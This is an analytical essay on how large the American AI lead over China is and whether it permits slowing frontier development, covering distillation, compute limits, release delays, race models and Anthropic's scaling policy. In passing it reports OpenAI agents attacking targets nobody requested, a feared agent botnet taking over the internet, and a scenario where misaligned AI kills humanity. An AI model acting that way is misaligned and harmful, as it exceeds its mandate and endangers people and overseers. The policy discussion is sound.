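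It isn't clear whether this acceleration has begun. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks suggest a faster trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

China might also speed up for reasons unrelated to American models. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian thinks neither talent nor electricity would matter much during a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, but it doesn't replace the advanced ones China lacks.

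### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk's analysis of a US slowdown compares two policies. One limits what companies can put into research, for example by capping their computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate the work. The other lets companies keep building but makes them delay releasing finished models for longer safety tests. The article concludes that under the research limits, the United States would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it, and that release delays would probably preserve the real lead and might widen it.

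The case for input limits rests on the fact that each further step in capability requires several times as much computing power. A company that gives up half of its computing power therefore loses much less than half of its capability. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, halving a company's computing power would set it back 3.2 months, according to the earlier formula for converting computing power into months.

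That is a one-off loss, because the calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. But developers also use computing power to find better algorithms. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so halving computing power would cut research speed to 71% of its usual level for as long as the limit lasted. For a one-year limit, the two methods give similar losses of 3.2 and 3.5 months. For a three-year limit, they give 3.2 and 10.5 months. With *a* = 0.5, the lead would shrink by only half of the loss.

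Release delays work differently because the company's own researchers can still use the new model. ChinaTalk considers a case in which following American companies saves Chinese developers about six months, and American companies hold models back for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then get new models to learn from about six months later, so the gap between the two countries' public models may hardly change.

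On ChinaTalk's figures, China is seven months behind by public release and nine months behind American companies' internal models. If a six-month delay didn't slow China at all, the public lag would drop to one month, but the lag behind internal models would stay at nine. If the delay slowed China by the full six months, the public lag would stay at seven months and the lag behind internal models would grow to 15.

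Most evaluators date models from their public release, so in the first case their results would make China appear to have almost caught up, even though the real lead hadn't changed. Officials who used the measured gap as their safety margin might then abandon a policy that hadn't reduced the lead.

Release delays, however, do little about dangers inside the company, whose staff could go on using the newest model to build the next one. IFP warns that a growing difference between internal and public models could also concentrate power in a single company. Release delays therefore protect the lead better than the other policy, but do less to slow the automated AI research that worries many supporters of pacing.

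ChinaTalk's reasoning also depends on how well Chinese developers can copy American models. The article describes a grey market of resellers that sell access to Claude through foreign proxies. Some resellers also sell their users' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. These workarounds would make copying American models more valuable, so China would lose more if American developers held back new ones. If safeguards against distillation worked perfectly, China would have less to lose from a delay.

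### Can policy lengthen the margin?

Ending distillation would lengthen the lead but might not allow much more total delay. Suppose China is 6.5 months behind with distillation and would be 13 months behind without it. With distillation, *a* is about 0.5 at best, so the margin is up to 13 months. Without it, the lead would gradually grow to 13 months, but China would be developing independently, so *a* would be 1 and the margin would again be 13 months.

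As long as distillation works, Chinese developers may be able to catch up in as little as 6.5 months by studying models that are already public. Blocking distillation before a slowdown begins removes that possibility, which makes it more certain how much delay the lead allows.

Restricting China's computing power is different because it also slows the independent part of Chinese progress. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* examines the November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It estimates that rented chips provide about a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. Every ten percentage points of this rented power that the rule actually stops would put China's total supply for such training a little over a month behind by the end of 2028, and stopping half would put it five or six months behind.

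This is a delay in computing power, and the delay in capability would probably be shorter. The delay also depends on enforcement. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, and ByteDance runs a very large recommendation system and probably rents much of the capacity at the largest sites in Malaysia. Intermediaries may also continue to supply chips illegally.

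### Proposals for running below full speed

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed four ways for the US government to pace American companies:

| Proposal | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Spend all their computing power on serving outside customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares | Spend, for example, 70% on outside customers and 25% on published safety research | It gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak |
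| Older models only | Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Stay below a set level, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month | It relies on assessors' judgement, which companies and governments could influence |

The group would start with the simplest measures, then adopt either minimum shares or the rule on older models as it moves towards a limit on risk. It favours the limit on risk in the long run because such a limit rewards a company for making its systems safer, not just for being slow.

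Minimum shares of 70% and 25% would leave 5% of computing power for capabilities research. AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5% would, making the effective share about 10%. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Qian, projected that OpenAI and Anthropic would spend about 62% of their combined computing power on training by late 2026. Under the square-root rule, going from 62% to 10% would slow research to about 40% of its previous speed. A seven-month lead would then last about 12 months with *a* = 1 and 23 months with *a* = 0.5. This estimate is very rough because it applies the rule to a much larger change than Parrack considers.

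The rule on older models would have little effect unless AI greatly speeds up research, so people who doubt that speedup have less reason to object. But the rule could help Chinese developers, who could buy access to an American company's newest model through a reseller and use it for AI research immediately, while the company itself would have to wait nine months.

AI Futures Project thinks aggressive pacing should begin around when AI can fully automate coding, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree among themselves about whether to start now. Slowing down early could use up part of the lead before it is most needed, but it would give the government practice and companies time to improve their security.

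Parrack is less worried about using up the lead. The United States as a whole has about nine times China's computing power, so even if the two countries' models were equally good, it could run about nine times as many AI workers. It could also match China's research effort and still have far more computing power left over for safety, the economy and defence. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate. A single American company's advantage over China's best developer would then be smaller than 3.5-fold and might disappear.

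### Why a bigger lead allows more safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the choice between speed and safety in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

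A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 1, a team considers losing to its rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the trailing team must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting safety to win is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can safely choose

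*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With complete enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts the risk to 40%. Better relations with a rival can therefore reduce the risk as much as a bigger lead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team has less reason to cut safety to the exact level needed to win if it doesn't know how close its rival is. This is a reason to doubt that better measurements of the Chinese lag will make restraint easier, although a government that wrongly believes it is losing may also take reckless risks.

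The model has only one winner and leaves out following, but following is easy to add in the case of complete enmity. If only a fraction *a* of the speed the leader gives up becomes an advantage for its rival, the leader can choose *s* = Δ/*a*. With a lead of 0.3 and *a* = 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. The same adjustment turned a lead of *G* months into a margin of *G*/*a*.

### What developers could do with the time

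Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sorts plans for reducing the risk of misaligned AI by how much time and political will there is:

| Plan | Conditions | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement | Around ten years |
| B | The US government makes lead time a national security priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend much of its lead | Two to nine months |
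| D | The company is unwilling, but a small group of its staff takes the risk seriously | Little or none |

A lead of seven to 14 months covers the upper part of Plan C's range and the lower end of Plan B's. But the lead in Plan C is over every less careful developer, including American ones. If one American company slows down alone, another may overtake it within weeks, however far behind China is. To use the national lead, the leading American companies would all have to slow down together, either by agreement or because the government made them.

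AI Futures Project similarly thinks American pacing alone could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. In one example, its hypothetical risk assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% at full speed and around 40% if the United States adopted a limit on risk while staying ahead of China. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the group considers even a year valuable. Companies could use the time to withdraw a model that misbehaved, choose designs whose reasoning people can read, and monitor systems more closely.

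The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, involves a much shorter lead. By autumn 2027 a fictional American company has evidence that its most advanced AI is misaligned, and its Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one ending the company carries on, and the AI eventually kills humanity. In the other the company shuts the model down and goes back to a weaker system that people can understand better.

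Two months alone would not be enough for that work. In the slowdown ending, the government uses the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry, to move computing power from other American companies to the leader. The leader can then spend time on safety and still move quickly. This is close to Parrack's argument that spare computing power can make up for a short lead, but it is only a story about how such a plan might succeed and isn't evidence that it would.

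### The pauses of 2026

The pauses American companies took in 2026 were much shorter than any of these margins. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, according to Axios. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Earlier in the summer, a US export restriction forced Anthropic to halt its activities for two weeks, according to TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026). The article's wording is loose, and the restriction seems to have affected releases more than research. Claude Fable 5, one of the company's models, was still unavailable on 1 July.

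Two weeks is about 12% of a four-month margin and 3% of a 14-month one. A six-week pause would use about 35% of the shorter margin or 10% of the longer one. These figures are too high for the pauses in August, because both companies continued other research.

Some of the time lost by slowing down might have been lost to accidents anyway. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace could prevent the accidents that force companies to stop, such as the incidents that led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. If accidents stop a company's work for one month a year, it could make the same progress by working at eleven-twelfths of full speed all year without accidents.

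Many safety rules wouldn't require a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years and argues that the effect of safety rules is tiny by comparison. That may be true of rules on testing and reporting, but the argument doesn't apply to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Even one year would require the equivalent of 26 two-week pauses by every leading American developer.

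## How the estimates are used for and against restraint

People who agree on the length of the American lead still disagree about whether to slow down, because the lead bears on only one of three quantities in the decision. Suppose a slowdown lowers the chance of an AI disaster by *r* and raises the chance that China takes the lead by *q*. Let *c* be how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with the disaster, so that *c* = 1 means equally bad. The slowdown is then worthwhile if

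*r* > *q* × *c*

If restraint lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, and a Chinese lead would be half as bad as the disaster, the United States should accept restraint as long as it raises the chance of a Chinese lead by less than 20 points. Measuring the lag helps to estimate that rise, but not how much restraint lowers the chance of disaster or how bad a Chinese lead would be.

The debate has five main positions, and they differ at least as much over *r* and *c* as over the lag.

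| Position | American lead it assumes | Lag that would change its conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is too thin to spend | 3 to 9 months | None, for those who think AI poses little danger; for the rest, probably well over a year |
| Widen the lead and slow down within it | At most 6 to 12 months | Near zero would rule out slowing down alone; 12 to 24 months would allow a year or two |
| The lead is already long enough | 7 months to 2 years | A few weeks for safety rules; a few months for a real slowdown |
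| No number will settle it | Several months | None |
| Slow down together | Far less than the years needed | Several years |

### The lead is too thin to spend

David Sacks opposes strict regulation because he thinks it could erase a U.S. lead of only a few months. Trump calls the lead large but reaches the same conclusion. In September 2026 he rejected calls to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, as The New Indian Express reports in *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) sides with Trump.

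These are mostly assertions. Anthropic disagrees with the conclusion but provides better arguments for it. Its *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that a government can deploy a new military AI capability within weeks. It also argues that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself. Even a brief Chinese lead could therefore do lasting harm.

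Because estimates of the lag are uncertain, a government that slowed down would have trouble knowing when it had used up its lead. If a brief Chinese lead could be disastrous, even a small chance of one is a reason to be cautious about slowing down.

This argument is strong against a long slowdown but weak against a short one. With China six months behind, a two-week delay hardly changes the chance of a Chinese lead, so *q* is close to zero. The argument counts against an "FDA for AI", which Sacks fears, only if approval would delay American progress for months.

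The lag doesn't matter to some supporters of this position. The New Indian Express reports that Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay. If he is right, *r* is zero, and a slowdown would be pointless even with a ten-year lead. People who take the danger seriously but fear China more should become willing to slow down once the lead is long enough. If a measured lag of, say, 18 months wouldn't change their minds, they object to a slowdown for some reason other than the size of the lead.

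### Widening the lead first

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. First, he thinks AI has advanced "drastically faster" since the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in the incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

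He says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. This is his answer to people who ask what developers would do with extra time.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic has committed itself to this step.
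2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The Chinese lag limits the second step. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". The 2028 paper gives a target of 12 to 24 months. It says American models are at least several months ahead, and that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could lock in the target lead. Amodei wants the same amount of time for alignment, "an extra year or two".

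Anthropic also argues that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. By this reasoning, a longer lead would make restraint more likely as well as less risky.

In the paper's bad scenario for 2028, China is "neck-and-neck" with the United States, and its models are only a few months behind. By that description, the race was already close to neck-and-neck in 2026. But if AI research accelerates as Anthropic expects, a gap of a few months would mean a larger difference in capability in 2028 than it did in 2026.

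The dates are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to widen the lead before slowing down. The longer lead hoped for in the paper would come by 2028, but the dangerous swarm that Amodei fears could appear between March and September 2027, so waiting for that lead could mean slowing down too late.

Amodei therefore proposes combining pacing in the US with export controls on China. The New Indian Express calls this a tension that his essay doesn't resolve. The two policies are arithmetically compatible, since the American lead would grow by two months if pacing delayed American developers by three months and export controls delayed Chinese ones by five. It is harder to say how China would respond.

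The newspaper discusses a model of a two-player race from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The model has four parameters: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. It produces four situations:

| Situation | What the players do |
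|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the trailing player sprints to overtake it |

The New Indian Express reads Amodei as assuming Subversion and hoping to prevent it with export controls. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the trailing player comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, not when its supply of chips falls. The newspaper notes that Amodei gives chips three paragraphs of his essay and sharing incident data with Beijing one sentence.

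That finding concerns whether China would want to sprint. Chip controls could still protect an American lead by slowing its sprint. The model therefore supports adding shared evidence of danger to Amodei's plan, but it doesn't show that export controls are useless.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more specific about the lead in a second essay, published on 30 November 2026 (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). He writes that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The upper half of that range is longer than most measured lags, although it could be right for unreleased models.

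### Slowing down alone

Amodei may already have much of the lead he wants. If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, a lead of 6 to 12 months allows a delay of 12 to 24 months, the same "extra year or two". Keeping three months of that lead in reserve would reduce the delay to 6 to 18 months.

ChinaTalk concludes from a similar estimate of dependence that the United States "could regulate on its own, without necessarily needing an agreement with China". The commentator thezvi largely agrees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier much further. He also endorses Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to restrain China, including three bills Amodei wants Congress to pass.

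Supporters of this position often rely on a longer lead than the tests show. Astral Codex Ten uses its own estimate of one to two years, which is based on computing power, and describes a Chinese plan to live with a gap of that size. In this account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it would follow American models closely and try to win through applications such as robots, drones and missile targeting.

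Astral Codex Ten thinks ordinary safety rules affect the race so little that "even the sign is uncertain", so the shorter measured lag barely weakens the case for them. Some rules could lengthen the lead, for example by making it harder to steal a model's weights. But the emphasis on applications weakens any claim that a lead in models guarantees safety. If China gets more military use out of older models, the United States could have models a year ahead and still lose part of its advantage.

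*Regulate or Compete?* argues that the American lead and the risks of AI are both large enough to justify guardrails, even if they slow innovation somewhat. It adds that people overestimate the advantages of China's autocratic system and that the United States benefits from its alliances. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, similarly thinks the West could pace AI development without losing its dominance because China is "too far behind".

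For a real slowdown, as opposed to rules on testing, the conclusion depends on both the lag and how much Chinese developers need American work. If they need it much less than ChinaTalk estimates, the conclusion could be wrong even if every measurement of the lag stayed the same.

### Why no lead feels sufficient

Qian doubts that a better estimate of the gap would persuade many people in Washington. She argues that the current policy amounts to "the larger, the better", with no point at which the lead is large enough to give some of it up. *Regulate or Compete?* gives some historical support for her view, noting that people also used the fear of losing to China to argue against privacy rules and against breaking up large technology companies.

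She describes a "but China" bundle, a set of arguments in which any Chinese strength is a reason not to regulate American AI. Some are about inputs to AI development, such as talent, electricity and data, and others are about results, such as sales, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. Someone who learns that Chinese models are still months behind can always switch to another of these arguments.

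Her examples concern the danger that China would speed up while America slowed down:

- **Talent.** Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but people of Chinese origin still made up 35.7% of the top American AI researchers in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of that year.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity.
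- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and large platforms such as WeChat keep outside crawlers away. Raw data also matters less than it did. Pre-training's share of the computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026.

The argument about electricity is the strongest, because chips clearly limit how much of the extra power Chinese developers can use. The argument about data is less complete. Companies that own large closed platforms can use their own data even if they don't share it, and specialised data for post-training may be very valuable even in small amounts. On the second point, Qian says that China's industry for such data is at a very early stage and that Chinese developers still buy it from others.

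The anxiety Qian explains can still be reasonable. Someone who worries that China's chip supply will grow has a reason to want a larger lead than seems necessary from today's test results. Her argument works best against people who never say how large a lead they would accept. A government could answer it by committing in advance to a rule, such as accepting three months of delay as long as the measured lag is at least six months. Without such a rule, "get ahead first" can justify postponing restraint forever, as Qian warns.

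Bauschard also doubts that a lead in months can decide the issue, but he gives China's other strengths more weight than Qian does. Qian dismisses several of them because they wouldn't let China advance the frontier quickly. Bauschard asks why people treat model capabilities as decisive when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also determine national power. If he is right, a slightly better Chinese model would change less than Amodei fears, so *c* is smaller and a slowdown is easier to justify.

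He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react if America won the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that America would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other strength irrelevant. The second question is hard to answer for people who argue for racing on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", because control matters more as the AI becomes more powerful.

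### Slowing down together

The AI Futures Project considers the lead too short for a different reason. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. If that meant five years, the United States would need a lead of two and a half years, even if half of Chinese progress depended on American progress. A measured lag of either four or 14 months would be too short.

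Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing. The size of their lead would again limit how slowly they could go, so even this plan requires measuring the lag if diplomacy fails.

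His disagreement with Amodei is mainly about how much time safety work needs. Amodei's second essay proposes a legal "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Lifland has modelled this and two smaller measures that Anthropic has announced for itself:

| Measure | Median delay in Lifland's model |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all model improvements | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can automate nearly all white-collar work |
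| Waiting period of 14 days throughout the same period | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones |
| One delay of six weeks in pre-training | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |

These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. But they suggest that the present lead is long enough for Amodei's proposals. The longest delay in the table, five months, would use up only two and a half months of lead if Chinese developers were half dependent, but nearly all of a six-month lead if they were fully independent. Lifland's slowdown would last years, longer than any lead that tests have found.

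The case for joint restraint was public before Amodei wrote about it. An open letter in July 2026 had already used the phrase in his title as its name. Amodei includes international coordination as his third step, but Lifland notes that the November essay hardly mentions it. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. A joint pause wouldn't allow China to overtake, so his answer would separate his worry about China from his other reasons for continuing.

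Alberto reports that Trump rejected the September proposal and that Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said it was an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance. The Chinese reaction suggests that asking China to slow down while trying to put it further behind makes a deal harder to reach, though first public reactions often differ from what governments accept in negotiations.

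Verification may be a bigger obstacle to restraint than the lag. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei cites the SALT agreements, which limited nuclear missiles, as a model for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside the companies could see the difference, so verification would depend on whether each government admitted them.

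### Why one lag supports opposite policies

Sacks and Lifland both think the United States can't slow down alone for long. Sacks concludes that it shouldn't slow down, and Lifland concludes that it needs an agreement. They could accept the same lag and still disagree, because Lifland thinks a fast race is likely to end badly and that a deal is worth seeking. A shorter lag would strengthen both arguments.

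A longer lag leads to a similar disagreement. *Regulate or Compete?* argues that a large lead allows America to regulate, while Anthropic's 2028 paper argues for extending the lead, partly on the grounds that talks with China go best when America has a large advantage. That claim about talks is plausible if China fears falling further behind. But an agreement that froze AI at its current level would also preserve the American lead, so the further behind China was, the more it would give up by signing.

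The size of the gap therefore matters for the terms of a joint slowdown, even if it matters less for how much time the slowdown would gain. A country six months behind might demand permission to catch up before any limit applied to it. The United States would then have to give up its lead or risk losing the agreement. An accurate estimate of the lag would help both sides judge that trade, and it is more useful for that than for deciding whether to negotiate at all.

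### The lead clause in Anthropic's rules

One developer's promise to delay its AI work also depends on whether it has a lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In an appendix, Anthropic says that if it is ahead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

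This promise applies only if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. "Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

The clause covers every competitor, so an American rival can end the promised delay just as a Chinese one can. The gap between American companies therefore usually matters more than the Chinese lag. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic had no lead on the ECI, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked above its Claude Fable 5.1.

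A second promise applies when competitors are close. If all of them can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will delay its work until it reduces overall risk at least as much as they do. The promise does not apply if even one close competitor cannot make such arguments. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic both have highly capable models with strong safeguards, and a Chinese developer with weak safeguards will soon have a highly capable model too. Neither promise would then require Anthropic to delay. The length of the Chinese lag would matter because it would determine whether the Chinese developer would in fact have such a model soon.

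No published measure could settle whether Anthropic has a significant lead. The appendix doesn't define "significant" or "soon" in months, and the test depends on what the company believes. Public indices mostly cover released models, whereas the clause is about what competitors will soon develop. A high score across many benchmarks wouldn't show that a model could double the pace of AI research. Public tests could disprove a claimed lead, for instance if a rival released a model that clearly met the threshold, but they couldn't rule out an unreleased model that met it.

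Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it often won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. It could make the clause easier to check by publishing how large a lead it considers significant and what evidence it would use, even if it had to keep some details about its own models secret.

The clause is weaker than the company's earlier promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That summary didn't mention competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

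Anthropic's defence is that safety is a collective problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the company argues, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument applies the national argument about China to a single company, and it has the same weakness. It explains why an indefinite pause could be counterproductive, but not why a developer that is level with its rivals should refuse to delay for a few weeks.

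*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, adds that the old commitment was never absolute, because Anthropic could always revise it and the policy had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The author concedes that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still included the appendix on competitors.

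Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It did so without claiming a significant lead. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" given how close American companies are in the race. Lifland estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only days, because other research continued.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders can't verify the delay. Its author still believes some delay occurred, because the company disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. He had earlier dismissed a different Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same, as one the company would never have to keep. That earlier criticism applies equally to the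 policy's second promise, since a single rival can stop it from taking effect.

Amodei's main answer to such problems is embedded evaluators. They could check a training schedule and see unreleased models, although thezvi says companies haven't given them all the access that "employee-like" implies. Evaluators working only at Anthropic still couldn't tell how close its rivals were. A group with access to several American companies could compare them, but it would have to estimate how advanced Chinese developers are from their public models.
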